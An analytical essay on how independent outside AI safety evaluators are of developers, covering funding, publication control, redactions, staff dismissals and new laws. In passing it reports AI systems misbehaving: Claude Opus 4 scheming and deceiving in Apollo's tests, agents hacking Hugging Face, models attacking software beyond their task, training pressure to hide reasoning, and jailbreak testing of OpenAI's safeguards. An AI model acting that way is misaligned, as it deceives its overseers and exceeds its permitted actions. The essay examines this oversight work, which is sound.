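But these clients left after the scandal. Reputation prevents a bad audit only if the auditor expects to be caught. If going easy on a client earns an evaluator $5 million and exposure would cost it $50 million, leniency pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 10%. An unsafe model may not do visible harm for years, if ever, and until it does, nobody learns that the evaluator was careless.

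For reputation to keep an auditor honest, the person making the decision also has to bear the loss if that reputation suffers. Enron's $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by DeAngelo's argument Andersen should have been willing to lose the account. But losing it would have been a disaster for the partner who ran it. In Gujarat, reputation probably made audits worse, because the plants were the auditors' customers and most plant owners would have wanted an auditor known for finding nothing.

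AI evaluators face competing pressures. Donors and other researchers want METR's results to be credible, and a nonprofit that loses their trust has little other support. But developers decide which evaluators to invite back. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that not being paid isn't enough, because an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report also has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

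### The September letter and the Accenture deal

In the AI Evaluator Forum's letter of 18 September 2026, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the other signatories asked for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They set three minimum conditions for this, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
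- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with those companies.
- The evaluator should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

Under these conditions, a developer can still choose its evaluator, pay it a flat fee, and hire a different one next time. This is a fairly large gap, because if a harsh report means no further contracts, the evaluator's income depends in practice on its findings.

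On the day of the letter, Anthropic announced that Accenture would be its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly. It called the work urgent and said the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term.

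Direct payment doesn't breach the letter's conditions, but Accenture's other business with Anthropic probably does. In December 2025, the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's Claude models (Anthropic, 2025). Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) describes the deal as a way for Anthropic to distribute its products, with Accenture helping large organisations adopt Claude and the two companies selling joint products to banks, hospitals and governments. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also points out the conflict with the letter.

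A bad safety report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales. In one respect this is worse than Andersen's position at Enron. Andersen earned consulting fees from Enron, but it wasn't selling Enron's products. American rules generally bar a financial auditor from having any direct business relationship with a client beyond ordinary purchases, so a joint business group would almost certainly disqualify it. (Accenture began as Arthur Andersen's consulting arm, and broke away before Enron collapsed.)

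In its favour, Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival. It also announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI in December 2025, so it doesn't need Claude to outsell rival models. Its business customers would presumably blame it if an AI system it had both tested and installed went wrong. The arrangement is non-exclusive, and Accenture plans to evaluate other developers too, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. But an evaluator that sells several developers' models still has an interest in customers believing that AI is safe to buy.

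A rule against other commercial business is sensible, but the people who wrote the letter also have an interest in it. The rule shuts out large consulting firms and favours small specialist nonprofits, many of which compete for the same work.

### METR's funding and its ties to Anthropic

METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It recently evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and it took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. It doesn't seem to need the money, since in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But it does accept large amounts of free computing from developers for its tests.

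Critics have instead asked where METR's donations come from. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among those who question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The Substack writer Kevin Bass has made the most detailed criticism, in a post that had nearly five million views when Protos covered it in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Bass claims that METR depends for funding on Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic, through two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, but Protos did not check this claim.

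Forbes estimated that Moskovitz and his wife had donated a stake of up to 0.8% of Anthropic to a nonprofit vehicle. At the company's May valuation, a 0.8% stake would be worth over $7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in their foundation and bring no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that his organisation did not receive the shares. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

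Even if Bass has traced the money correctly, it would bias METR's work only if the donors wanted favourable reports about Anthropic, METR knew or guessed this, and its staff gave in. A foundation with Anthropic shares has more to give away if the company prospers, but people who fund AI safety research tend to do so because they are worried about AI companies, and such donors might prefer a harsh report. METR's public record also counts at least a little against the accusation, because in May METR concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

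Financial auditing mostly avoids arguments about motive by banning certain ties. An accountant can't own even one share of a company while auditing it, however honest the accountant is. The ban protects "independence in appearance", which matters because outsiders can't observe what an auditor is thinking. These rules barely cover donors, because accounting firms don't have any.

Personal ties are better documented, because METR disclosed them. Some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those companies' staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that under the rules for accountants METR would probably have to withdraw. That may be right, but applying such a rule strictly might leave hardly anyone to do the work, because few people understand these models and many of them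 have worked, lived or studied together.

Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This seems more serious than the donations, because METR could replace a donor it lost, but only Anthropic can give it access to the company.

### OpenAI's four assessors

At least two of the four assessors in OpenAI's November 2026 programme work without a fee. Transluce is accepting no payment for its six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and office space. METR's policy is not to accept fees. It is unclear whether Apollo Research and Goodfire accept them.

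Goodfire is the least like an independent evaluator. thezvi thought its role seemed "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence, but an evaluator that a developer might buy has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

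The weak point in Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI is its renewal. The two intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. The pilot starts in early December, so Transluce's staff may well be writing up their findings while the company they are criticising decides how much access to give them next time. They may be honest anyway, but it would be better to agree both stages before the pilot starts.

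OpenAI's power to approve individual team members also covers Transluce's staff. The company can legitimately exclude someone over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. It could also use its veto to keep out a researcher who asks awkward questions, much as Bass was removed after Enron complained. Nobody has shown that OpenAI has done this, and it would be harder to do if the company had to explain each refusal to its board committee.

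OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* addresses where evaluation staff go next, with provisions on conflict disclosures and "cool off" periods. Such provisions matter more in AI than in accounting, because developers can offer a good evaluator far more money than a nonprofit can. Koivula and Tlaie also worry about people moving the other way. Evaluation organizations often recruit from AI companies, and these recruits may still hold shares they can't yet sell. An organization could keep them off evaluations of their former employer, but on a team of six that might exclude the best-informed member.

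### Pooled funds, government money and assignment

Some evaluators deal with the payment problem by refusing developers' money. AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing institute, took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind and accepts no cash from frontier AI companies or their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These evaluators then depend on philanthropy, which Koivula and Tlaie consider too unpredictable and small to support a whole field. Philanthropic funding can also raise questions about the donors, as it has for METR.

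The main alternatives repair different parts of independence.

| | Pooled industry fund | Government money | Assignment by a third body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Repaired if the fund also chooses evaluators | Repaired only if government also chooses | Repaired |
| Payment | Removes dependence on one developer, but not on the industry | Removes dependence on developers, but creates dependence on government | Unchanged if the developer still pays |
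| Ending the engagement | Developer can still refuse access | Developer can still refuse access | Repaired only if the developer must accept the evaluator |
| Other business | Needs a separate rule | Needs a separate rule | Needs a separate rule |
| Staff | Needs a separate rule | Needs a separate rule | Needs a separate rule |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to which each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, that would have been about $10–50 million per company, roughly what a large American company pays for its financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

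If five companies joined, the fund would have $50–250 million to spend, which is a lot for such a small field. But the companies could presumably stop contributing if they disliked the results. They might also share an interest in lenient testing, even though each would like its rivals to be tested strictly. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could bring the founding members together and provide the first money. Since the forum represents developers, who appointed the fund's board would matter a great deal. A compulsory levy would be harder for the companies to control.

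Government funding means an evaluator doesn't depend on developers for money, but it exposes the evaluator to politics. The White House's request that Anthropic and OpenAI withhold new models from UK AISI showed that a publicly funded evaluator can lose access for reasons unrelated to its work. A government that wants its country to win an AI race might also prefer not to hear bad news. And a grant doesn't give an evaluator the right to enter a developer's offices.

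Having a third body assign evaluators is the remedy closest to the Gujarat experiment, but current American proposals mostly concern licensing. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, provides for independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom, which helped draft part of the bill, has a framework in which the government would license these groups to test whether developers meet safety criteria. Governor Gavin Newsom of California has signed a state version into law, along with a bill that creates a registry of AI auditors. A Fortune article (2026) praised the federal bill for creating a market for verification outside the labs.

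Markets and licensing don't by themselves prevent lenient evaluations. In Gujarat, government-approved private auditors still gave clean reports to most of the plants that broke the particulate limit. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that without government oversight evaluators could start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep developers' business. Withdrawing lenient verifiers' licences would reduce that risk, but the regulator would first have to identify them. Developers who can pick any licensed verifier will have an incentive to look for the most lenient one.

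Assigning evaluators would be politically difficult. After the financial crisis, the US Senate voted in 2010 for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain new securities, so that issuers could no longer shop for a good rating. Congress reduced this to a study in the final law, and regulators never adopted the scheme. AI evaluators are also harder to interchange than engineers who measure soot, because a team that specialises in biological weapons can't stand in for one that studies deception. With only a few dozen evaluators in the world, an assigning body might find just two or three suited to a given job, which would leave little room for random assignment. Even so, having a public body choose between two suitable evaluators would be better than letting the developer choose.

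Proposals for AI have focused less on the repeat measurements in Gujarat, which may have been the most important part of that reform. Koivula and Tlaie mention only in passing the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks the first one's work. A fund or regulator could pay another evaluator to repeat a random sample of tests on the same version of the model. The two evaluators would often get different results for innocent reasons, since results depend heavily on the set-up, and somebody would have to look into each difference. But an evaluator who expected a second team to run the same tests would have a reason to be careful, even if the developer had chosen and paid the evaluator.

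## Who controls what is published

Even a careful evaluator with no reason to please the developer may be unable to tell the public what it found, because its contract usually gives the developer some control over the report. The developer may have the power to approve or redact the report, decide when it appears, or decline to confirm what staff said.

Approval rights can hide the most, because a developer that has to approve a report can stop its publication altogether, and readers may never learn that it existed. Suppose evaluators complete 100 assessments and find serious problems in 30 of them. If developers block 20 of those 30, the public sees 80 reports, of which only 10 describe serious problems. Serious problems then seem to affect one model in eight, when the evaluators found them in three in ten. Readers who knew that 100 assessments had been completed would at least know that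 20 were unpublished.

Redaction removes particular facts but leaves the rest of the report public. If the evaluator marks each gap, readers know where something is missing. Otherwise they can't tell a weak argument from one whose evidence was redacted.

A developer can hide things that nobody wrote down, such as a manager's decision to ignore a warning, by declining to confirm what staff said. An evaluator might hear about the decision from three people and still be unable to publish it.

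A developer that controls only the timing of publication can still make a finding much less useful by delaying it until after the model's release. Outside reviews tend to come late even if nobody is stalling. METR's *Updates* page lists its two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under 20 October and 5 November, so for about two months readers had little but the company's own account of those risks. Some delays are justified. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system over the summer, and publishing the details at once might have helped an attacker. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A similar deadline for AI evaluations would give developers time for repairs without letting them postpone a report indefinitely.

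### The terms of recent engagements

Recent agreements differ a lot in what the developer can hold back and what the evaluator can say about it. The terms below come from accounts by Reuters, UA.News, thezvi, and Wijk and colleagues.

| Engagement | What the developer can hold back | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, bottom tier (SecureBio) | The whole report | Only what Anthropic approves |
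| Anthropic, middle tier | Limited passages | Can publicly challenge a redaction |
| Anthropic, top tier (METR) | Customer data, legally privileged material, details of model architecture | Can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the content |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face report (METR and Redwood) | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Whether OpenAI removed anything important; further description in agreed wording |
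| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion; staff statements that OpenAI won't confirm | How the omissions limit Apollo's conclusions |

SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its current review, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights afterward. Anthropic may base that decision on the same report it can veto. A trial period for a new evaluator is reasonable, but it would be less awkward if Anthropic gave up its veto from the start and limited only the access.

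Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo can report that. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and from the claims of a single employee who may well be mistaken, but it also gives the company a say over the evidence that is hardest to get elsewhere. To ask for an attestation, Apollo presumably has to tell OpenAI what it has heard, which could reveal who said it. OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, although it can redact the evidence behind that finding.

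Transluce will not be able to publish its results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi. This is a serious limit because some of the worst risks may arise before release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's alignment tests work well on public models but badly on an internal one, it could publish only the finding about public models.

OpenAI's redactions to METR's report on GPT-5 removed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report, according to an online comment by METR's Lucas Sato. He said that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

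OpenAI's requested change to METR's account of the gpt-oss review is harder to justify. METR had recommended that OpenAI give clear criteria for its safety thresholds, and it compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to discuss how the company had responded. METR (2025) disclosed that OpenAI had asked METR to remove the comparison because the company considers pre-release drafts confidential. The removal did not change METR's conclusions, but it left readers with one less way to see what OpenAI had changed in response to outside criticism.

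Anthropic has allowed more of this kind of comparison. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that an earlier version listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed many of them. In May 2026, METR published both the original and the updated version of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, with an account of the differences.

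METR has also reported on what Anthropic redacted from its own risk reports. For the 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR both the full text and the redacted text, and asked it to comment publicly on four points:

- the general nature and extent of the redactions
- whether Anthropic's stated reasons justified them
- whether they struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report

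METR (2026) applied the same criteria to Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that METR had seen five passages omitted from the public version of the February risk report. This practice gives readers a second opinion on redactions to the developer's report, but redactions to the evaluator's own report need the same treatment.

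### The October negotiations

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

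The companies reportedly feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of Reuters' sources said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the embedded teams and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An employee who watched the team might prevent leaks, but would also learn which faults the evaluator was looking for.

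Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

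These replies don't really refute the story, since Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. A right to redact can also come close to a right to approve if "confidential" is defined broadly enough. A contract that Reuters saw bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The terms Anthropic announced for METR on 15 October were clearly better than what the companies had reportedly been seeking ten days earlier. The negotiations may have been moving toward those terms anyway, but the public promises probably helped, because evaluators could hold the companies to them.

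### Edits to the Hugging Face report

The report on the Hugging Face hack opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Wijk and colleagues had given OpenAI a private version with more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with special brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures, such as how much data there was.

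A paraphrase can preserve the meaning of an extract, but other researchers can't check it against the original. This matters here because the authors were sometimes unsure what the agents meant. They marked the uncertain passages, which was a good way to limit the problem.

Wijk and colleagues changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They wrote that they had been "consciously aware" that a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting, though they stood by their substantive claims.

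The authors deserve credit for admitting this, but it is also worrying. OpenAI had no formal power over tone, but it had influence anyway because the authors wanted future investigations to happen. A better contract wouldn't remove that pressure. If the law required outside investigations of serious incidents, evaluators would have less reason to worry about putting developers off.

Facts left out of a report are also unlikely to reach the public another way. METR tells its staff not to comment on developers based on non-public information, and rehearses awkward questions with new employees. It warns that even confirming that METR doesn't have access to something can reveal information. Developers would be unlikely to share secrets with a less careful organisation.

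### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI fired the researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026, and all three later criticised the company's November terms. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports Korbak's claim that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees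 question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denied it. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three fired researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but it did not say publicly what else the researchers had done. thezvi acknowledges that a company may have legal and practical reasons for not explaining a dismissal.

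Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. An employee might break a rule about sensitive information while giving an evaluator something it needed. Even if OpenAI was fully justified, the firings could discourage other employees, who don't know exactly what the three did and so can't be sure how to avoid doing the same. Balesni wrote in a post quoted by CNBC that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. The letter asked OpenAI to set clear rules for how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, so it should be willing to publish such rules.

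Evaluators depend on conversations with staff partly because records can mislead without explanation. The Hugging Face investigators first received about 285 transcripts of agents' work. When they asked how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts, they learned that staff had searched for signs of intrusion. They later received an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for contact with the agents' message board. An investigator who hadn't asked, or who had received a guarded answer, might have drawn conclusions about all the agents from the ones that looked most like hackers.

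Fear also affects whether anyone reports a problem without being asked. Suppose five employees know about a fault, and each independently has a 50% chance of telling an evaluator. The chance that at least one will speak is 97%. It falls to 41% if each person's chance is 10%, and to about 10% if each person's chance is 2%. A public dismissal probably affects all five in the same way, so the evaluator can't count on one of them being unusually brave.

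Even when a developer encourages employee interviews, few may take place. For METR's 2025 review, Anthropic openly asked for volunteers and let METR contact employees privately. METR wanted to compare what employees knew with the company's written answers. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with those answers.

### Secrets that bear on risk

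Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. Customers' data should stay private, and a full description of how agents broke into real systems could help other attackers. A company that has spent heavily on a training method can also reasonably object to revealing it to rivals.

Publication raises the same difficulty as access to records, because a trade secret may also be evidence about a risk. In its 2025 report, Anthropic argued that its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 also held for Opus 4.1. That argument depended partly on how the two models differed. The report also relied on an estimate of how much more computing, in effect, had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR considered these the only redacted facts that were material to its assessment, but still thought Anthropic was right to withhold the details. It recommended summarising them instead, and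 Anthropic then revised the public report to say more. Something similar should be possible in many disputes, since a developer can often publish a range when the exact number is secret.

Confidential information can also influence a conclusion without appearing in the published review. METR asked Anthropic how far training might have pushed the model to hide bad reasoning. Anthropic first said the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its own report. METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers, but its review did tell readers that there had been some pressure of this kind. Anthropic later discussed the subject publicly, so at least some of what it had told METR in confidence did not have to stay confidential for long.

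Redacting evidence means readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement instead of checking it. This is tolerable if the evaluator saw everything and could state its conclusion freely. If the developer also controls the conclusion, readers have to trust the developer instead.

### Whether a right to dispute redactions is enough

Anthropic's compromise lets METR say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This is much better than requiring silence, because a public complaint would embarrass Anthropic, and the right to make one should give METR some bargaining power even if it never complains.

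But readers cannot judge the complaint. METR might say that a missing paragraph is essential, and Anthropic might say that it would only help competitors. METR would also be complaining publicly about a company that can end its access. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

The opening statement in the Hugging Face report suggests a partial solution. If every report had to state whether the developer had removed anything important, an evaluator could warn readers without starting a dispute with the developer. It could say that something was removed, or leave the statement out, and readers would notice. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions also helps readers see which claims to trust less.

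Neither arrangement settles who is right. In American lawsuits, a judge can read a disputed document privately and decide whether a party has to hand it over. AI developers and evaluators could give a similar job to someone neither of them employs, with a deadline for the decision. A board committee could do it instead, but would be less independent.

### Testing without an invitation

Researchers who test a public model without asking the developer avoid nearly all these restrictions on publishing. They haven't signed a non-disclosure agreement, and the developer can't approve or delay their reports. But they usually see only what an ordinary customer sees, and the developer can still close their accounts or threaten to sue. Terms of use often forbid what a safety test requires, such as trying to get harmful answers.

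In a 2024 open letter, more than 200 AI researchers asked companies for a "safe harbor" for responsible testing, ReadWrite reported. They argued that companies were applying rules against misuse too broadly and scaring off legitimate research. They also wanted direct channels for reporting flaws, so that researchers didn't have to shame a company on social media to get a response. The accompanying proposal combined a legal safe harbor, in which companies promise not to sue over good-faith research, with a technical one, which protects researchers from losing their accounts.

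Malicious users could exploit a safe harbour by claiming to be researchers. Companies could reduce this problem by requiring researchers to avoid harming anyone and to report dangerous flaws privately before publishing, but they might still struggle to distinguish researchers from malicious users during a test. A safe harbour also wouldn't help outsiders examine models that a developer uses only internally.

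American law offers these researchers only partial protection. Since 2022, Justice Department policy has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. In 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt research on generative AI from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' problems came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. A general legal safe harbour for AI testing appears to remain a proposal, so uninvited researchers still depend largely on each company's terms.

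## What must follow from a finding

Publishing a finding doesn't make a model any safer unless someone then does something about it. A finding can have at least five kinds of consequence:

- a fix, where the developer changes the model, its safeguards or a company procedure
- a delayed release, where the developer holds the model back until it has dealt with the problem
- a public correction, where the developer withdraws or revises a claim
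- a penalty, where a regulator or court punishes the developer for breaking a rule
- liability, where the developer has to compensate people its model harmed

In the United States, the first three are almost entirely up to developers. Penalties and liability don't depend on a developer's goodwill, but an evaluator's finding alone usually won't lead to either. California's frontier AI law of 2025 lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million from a large developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risks or breaks its own safety framework. A developer could therefore be penalized if an evaluator found that it had skipped a test it had promised, but probably not if the evaluator found that its model was dangerous and the developer had followed its framework and described the danger honestly.

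A developer is held liable only if somebody suffers harm and sues. If that happens, a developer that had received an evaluator's warning would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. This gives developers a reason to fix the problems evaluators find, but also a reason not to commission evaluations that might find any. The New York employers who paid for hiring audits and then declined to post them may have had a similar worry about liability.

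Other companies can also react to a bad report. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discussed insurance, procurement and investor pressure as ways to get developers to accept audits. An insurer could raise a developer's premium without proving that the developer had broken any rule, but only if the insurer had seen the report.

### Security flaws that OpenAI fixed

Findings by outside evaluators have led to fixes. In 2025, US CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a sophisticated attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day.

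UK AISI's work with OpenAI that year lasted longer. From May, its testers attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the safeguards for many harmful requests. They produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the flaws had let malicious content into or out of the product without triggering moderation. OpenAI responded to some reports by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining its classifiers.

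OpenAI reports that UK AISI concluded the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Late in the testing, finding a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and triggered many alarms, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. This account comes from the company whose product was flawed, but the evaluators have publicly supported it. UK AISI welcomed the companies' descriptions of the work, and NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, credited CAISI's research and evaluations with concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

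These evaluations were clearly substantive, although OpenAI was free to ignore every report. But security flaws are probably the findings developers are most willing to act on. OpenAI didn't want strangers taking over its customers' sessions, the fixes were fairly cheap, and anyone could check a fix by repeating the attack. If an evaluator instead reported that a model might be hiding its goals, the developer might have to retrain the model at great expense, nobody could be sure the retraining had worked, and the developer could reasonably doubt the finding. OpenAI's quick repairs in 2025 are therefore only weak evidence that a developer would act on such a finding.

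### Whether an outside finding has delayed a release

There seems to be no public case of a developer delaying a release because of an outside evaluator's finding. The closest may be Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests. Anthropic published this advice and released a later version, in which it believed it had largely fixed the problem. It didn't say that Apollo's advice had changed the launch date.

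OpenAI's own tests have had a bigger effect on its releases than outside tests have. According to ITPro, it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026 because the model didn't stay within the scope of its tasks. Weeks earlier, it had released GPT-6 Astra even though UK AISI had seen that model attack software outside its exercise in a pre-release test.

This comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show that OpenAI ignores outsiders. The later model may have behaved worse, and clearer instructions had nearly eliminated the earlier model's attacks in UK AISI's test. A developer may also have delayed a launch because of an outside finding without saying so, and the evaluator's contract might prevent the evaluator from disclosing it.

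Timing probably explains some of the difference. A developer's own staff can raise a problem months before a launch, while outsiders often get only a few days. By the time an outsider has a result, the developer may have announced a date and promised the model to customers, which makes a delay much more disruptive. If timing does matter in this way, giving evaluators access to earlier checkpoints would both help them find faults and make it easier for developers to act on the findings.

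### Alfour's case against evaluations

Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, thinks that AI evaluations do more harm than good. He wants donors to stop giving the field more money and possibly to end it altogether. His argument has three main premises:

1. Nobody has to act on a finding. Apollo's explanation of how its work reduces risk assumes that regulations will require outside audits, and will require action when the results are worrying. Alfour says there are no such regulations. As far as he knows, no outside evaluation has ever blocked, postponed or constrained a model.
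2. Evaluators depend on developers for access. Many of their staff also used to work for developers, share their social circles or might work for them next, so they will tend to worry about the same things and miss the same things.
3. Evaluations shift the burden of proof. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, so developers should have to show that their work is safe before continuing. Evaluators instead let developers continue until someone else shows that a particular model is dangerous.

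Alfour concludes that evaluators give developers free testing and good publicity while drawing money and talent away from campaigns for binding rules. He has an interest in this conclusion because he suggests funding ControlAI instead, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

Defenders of evaluation reply that some regulations exist, including the EU's, and that evaluators helped to bring them about. Lawmakers find it hard to require a test nobody knows how to run. If several organisations already run it, a law only has to make developers cooperate. On the burden of proof, defenders point out that in countries like the United States an activity is legal until someone persuades lawmakers to restrict it. Drug companies sold medicines without proving that they worked until 1962, when Congress required proof after a public outcry over a drug disaster. Congress could build on an agency that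 earlier laws had created.

METR has made some of Alfour's points itself. In an interview, its chief executive declined to describe its work up to then as "actually providing meaningful oversight". She said METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no formal permission to alert anyone to a concern. METR has also said it doesn't want to "safety-wash" developers by accident. It published a statement to correct the impression that it officially oversaw all the leading developers and would warn the public of anything alarming. It thought outside evaluation was limited more by developers' willingness to share information than by METR's own small staff. METR's terms have improved a lot since then, especially at Anthropic, but it still can't stop a release.

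The first premise was mostly true when Alfour wrote and is still partly true, since the new laws do much more to require audits than to require anyone to act on the results. But that doesn't make evaluations nearly worthless, because developers fix some faults voluntarily. Neither side has much evidence on whether evaluators have drawn effort away from campaigning or made laws easier to pass.

Who bears the burden of proof depends less on evaluators than on what happens when an evaluation is inconclusive. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 even though Apollo's tests of it had been inconclusive. If the law required proof of safety before a release, the same result would have counted against the model. Evaluators would do the same work under either rule, but they would be more necessary under the stricter one because someone would have to check the proof. Alfour is right, though, that the lack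 of a finding currently favours the developer, and that readers can mistake an evaluator's involvement for approval. UK AISI says it doesn't aim to declare any system safe.

### What the new laws require

Four sets of rules now either require outside AI evaluations or prepare the way for them.

| | Who picks the evaluator | What the evaluator judges | What a bad report triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
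| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The developer | Whether the developer followed the law and its own framework | Publication, and perhaps a lawsuit by the attorney general |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Mostly up to the parties | Nothing automatic |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer | How dangerous the model is | The developer must weigh it, and the regulator can step in |
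| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Probably the developer, from a licensed list | For the largest developers, whether the framework is good enough | Little until a catastrophe is near, according to supporters |

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of leading AI developers, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this its most significant departure from the California and New York laws. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. The details here follow the engrossed bill, the version one chamber had passed, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

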